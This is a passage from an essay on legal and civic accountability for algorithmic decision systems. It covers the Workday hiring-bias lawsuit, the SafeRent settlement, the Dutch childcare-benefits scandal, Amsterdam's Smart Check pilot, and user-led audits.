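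The agent theory rests on Mobley's allegation that employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. If a program only applies an employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence, the employer has made the decision. Lin accepted that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, does more because it recommends some candidates and rejects others. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, her main reason was that employers could otherwise escape liability by handing the decision to somebody else.

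Lin took the theory further under California law in June 2026, holding that an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination even if the employer it worked for would not be. Applicants from other states could also use California law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that she removed some claims, including one on behalf of Asian American applicants that the plaintiffs had added too late. If the theory survives, developers will find it much harder to pass all the blame to the employers who buy their tools.

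In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which people must choose to join, unlike a *class action*, which usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out. Her decision (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025) required only plausible allegations that the members were in a similar position. Its immediate effect was to let other applicants over 40 receive notice of the case.

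Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its tools differently. Judge Lin answered that everyone over 40 shared one central question, whether the recommendation system put them at a disadvantage. Workday also suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegations of widespread discrimination were no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

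Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley. Its support came before the administration turned against liability for unequal effects, and the private case has continued without the agency. In March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can sue over unequal effects under the federal age discrimination law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ended.

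The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those people. Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, nearly four years after Mobley sued.

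One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications to any employer fail. The plaintiffs would therefore have long lists of rejections from both groups even if the features made things somewhat worse for older people. A more useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each group of employers. The plaintiffs' expert could not do this because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include applicants' ages.

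### What court-ordered disclosure reveals

In US lawsuits, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other, a process called *discovery*. An auditor usually works with what the client provides, whereas a judge can punish a company that withholds evidence. Workday had to explain in writing that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in a CV with those in a job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. It also had to give the plaintiffs a list of its customers. In this case, 112 employers had switched on a disputed feature, and New York's published bias audits never include that kind of fact.

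But discovery has large gaps. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its own bias tests secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Any company can arrange its testing this way and learn how its product treats older applicants, who then have to find that out for themselves.

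The same ruling denied the plaintiffs the records of people who had applied for jobs with Workday's customers. Workday's contracts say that the customers own these data, so the court could not order Workday to produce them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, but these can reveal little about whom customers such as banks or hospitals reject.

The plaintiffs could still demand records from the employers directly, though that might mean hundreds of separate requests. They had received the customer list in October 2025 but had sent no demands by January 2026, when a judge said the evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The lawyers disputed this and said other firms might join them (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)). The episode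 shows how much members of a collective case depend on lawyers whom most of them did not choose.

### SafeRent and what a settlement leaves undecided

Tenants reached a result much sooner in a case against SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had a publicly funded housing voucher that would cover much of the rent, and references showing more than 15 years of rent payments. The management company turned her down because of her SafeRent score. When she appealed, it told her that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

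Louis sued SafeRent in 2022 with another tenant and a community organisation. They argued that the score put Black and Hispanic tenants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored housing vouchers. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead.

In November 2024, the court approved a settlement in which SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers anywhere in the United States for five years unless an independent organisation had validated the score. The restriction is a better remedy for voucher holders than an explanation would be, because landlords now have to look at the rest of their application.

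But SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether its score was discriminatory, so other screening companies can still argue that their scores are lawful. Tenants with bad credit and no voucher can still receive a score, and no public evidence shows whether the score predicts unpaid rent.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. It settled a class action over the debts in 2020, but the settlement did not establish whether officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After a royal commission uncovered evidence about what they knew, the claimants went back to court, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

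### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority administers an allowance that pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and it settles the amount later. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, if a family received €10,000 and had to pay €2,000 itself, but could prove only €1,500 of that payment, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It often denied a manageable payment plan to parents it believed had acted with intent or gross negligence.

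From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and staff examined the new applications with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. People with low incomes were also more likely to get a high score. Officials who received a flagged file could not see why the model had chosen it, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be.

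Parents could also get into trouble without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them. In 2014 they did this to several hundred families, many with a migration background, who used an agency in Eindhoven. A fairer model would not have helped these families or softened the all-or-nothing rule for anyone.

Tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they did not owe, or far more than they owed. Many lost their savings, jobs or homes. The national statistics office found that the authorities had placed 1,675 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2021. When it later compared affected families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely, although some parents blame the debts.

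Parents complained from the start. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, began contesting the decisions in 2014 and found that the authority was withholding documents. The National Ombudsman investigated the cases of 232 families and recommended compensation in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, also warned the authority in a memo that it had acted wrongly. Her superiors ignored it, and it did not become public until 2020.

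For years, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule that had ruined the parents, so even those who took an individual challenge through every step lost. The court changed its position only in October 2019.

The pressure that finally worked came from politicians, journalists and parents at the same time. Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, members of parliament from different parties, kept asking questions when ministers gave incomplete answers. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL published leaked documents and parents' accounts, which gave the two politicians more to ask about. Some parents who demanded their own files received page after page of blacked-out text and showed the pages to the press.

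In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, though the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges.

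The government pays at least €30,000 to parents it recognises as victims and has cancelled many of their debts. Parents who lost more can claim more, but assessing those claims has taken years. The compensation scheme will cost billions of euros, far more than the checks could have saved.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from the scandal. It built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, documented the project in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters unusually good access to the model and its test results.

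The developers chose a model whose calculations people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out nationality, sex and age, as well as postcodes, which could stand in for ethnicity. The first version was still biased, so they reweighted the training examples until the bias was mostly gone. They tested the revised model on real applications for three months in 2023.

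| Stage | Whom the model wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| First version, past cases | People without Dutch nationality and people with a non-Western background |
| Corrected version, past cases | Little difference between these groups |
| Corrected version, live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The correction had fitted the model to old cases, but new applicants were different. The old cases were also a poor guide because they included only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. In the pilot, the model flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding real problems. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in late 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000.

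The city had consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, well before the pilot. The council opposed the project because its members feared discrimination and objected to treating people who needed help as possible fraudsters. The developers could respond to the fear of discrimination with bias tests, but no improvement to the model could address the objection to the system's purpose. The city went ahead despite the council's opposition.

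### Consultation and the power to refuse

Amsterdam did much more than most governments to hear the people affected, and its decision to stop was admirable. But it stopped because the model performed badly. If the pilot had gone well, the council's opposition would probably have made no difference. The parents in the childcare scandal had even less influence. The tax authority knew about the harm because they kept reporting it in thousands of objections and appeals, but they had no way to make it stop.

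The LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* distinguishes improving existing systems from asking whether they should be used at all. Consultation is usually about improvements, because it begins after an organisation has decided to build a system. People can sometimes stop a system's use by going to court. In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find possible benefit fraud, after civil rights groups, a union federation and two writers sued. They did not have to prove that the system was biased, because the court found the law behind it too opaque to justify the intrusion into people's private lives.

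Some employees have a say before their employer introduces a system. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which the staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council does not have a veto, but the employer has to negotiate. Job applicants and people rejected by a landlord's software have no comparable elected council.

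Critics of participation ask who can speak for a community. A dozen or so council members cannot represent every welfare recipient in Amsterdam, and the people with the most difficult lives have the least time for meetings. Recipients also disagree with each other. Some may want stricter checks because they think fraud turns voters against welfare. Choosing council members by election or at random would help. Representation is also less of a problem when the council describes experience, since even a few recipients can explain what happens to a family during six weeks without money.

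Sloane, Moss and colleagues point out in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that participation can also become unpaid work for the organisation that wants the system. The organisation could pay participants instead. Paying 15 members €30 an hour for 40 hours each on a project like Smart Check would cost €18,000, less than 4% of what Amsterdam spent. The members would also need money for an independent expert, or they would have to rely on the developers' explanations of their own tests.

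Consultation for show is hard to prevent. An organisation can hold meetings, change nothing and then cite the meetings as proof of public support. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation from manipulation up to citizen control, and classes consultation without power as tokenism. Requiring organisations to answer each objection in writing would help, but they could still reject every one.

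Giving affected people an absolute veto also has dangers, because taxpayers have a legitimate interest in preventing fraud and one group could block a system that would help another. A power to delay would be a reasonable compromise for public agencies. If a body like the Participation Council objected, the project would stop until elected councillors had debated the objection and voted in public. Amsterdam's politicians might still have approved Smart Check, but they would have had to defend its purpose as well as its error rates.

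### Audits led by users

People affected by a system can also gather their own evidence. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this. A user rates a few online comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more. It then shows where those predictions differ from the ratings of a commercial system for detecting abusive comments. Seventeen people without technical training used the tool and found problems that experts had already reported, as well as some that had received little attention, such as the system's tendency to flag slurs that minority groups have reclaimed.

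*WeAudit* (2025), by Wesley Deng and colleagues, tested a similar idea on image generators. Over three weeks, 45 users compared the pictures that different prompts produced, reported biases and discussed each other's reports. Ten people who worked on such products then assessed the results. The WeAudit tool helped users notice harms and describe them in ways that developers could act on. Both studies are good evidence that ordinary users can find problems that professionals miss, but weaker evidence that companies will fix them. Both also concern systems that anyone can try out, whereas benefits claimants cannot run a fraud model themselves.

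Uber drivers in Britain have examined how they are paid by pooling data that each had a legal right to request. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues worked with 258 drivers who had used data protection law to request their own records, which together covered about 1.5 million trips. After Uber introduced a new pay algorithm in 2023, the company's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Hourly earnings fell for most of the drivers.

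The drivers had volunteered, so they may not be typical. But no driver could have found the pattern from their own data alone, and no employer or auditor had to agree to the study. Worker Info Exchange, the organisation that helped the drivers get their data, has since demanded that Uber stop using the algorithm and threatened a collective lawsuit in the Netherlands.
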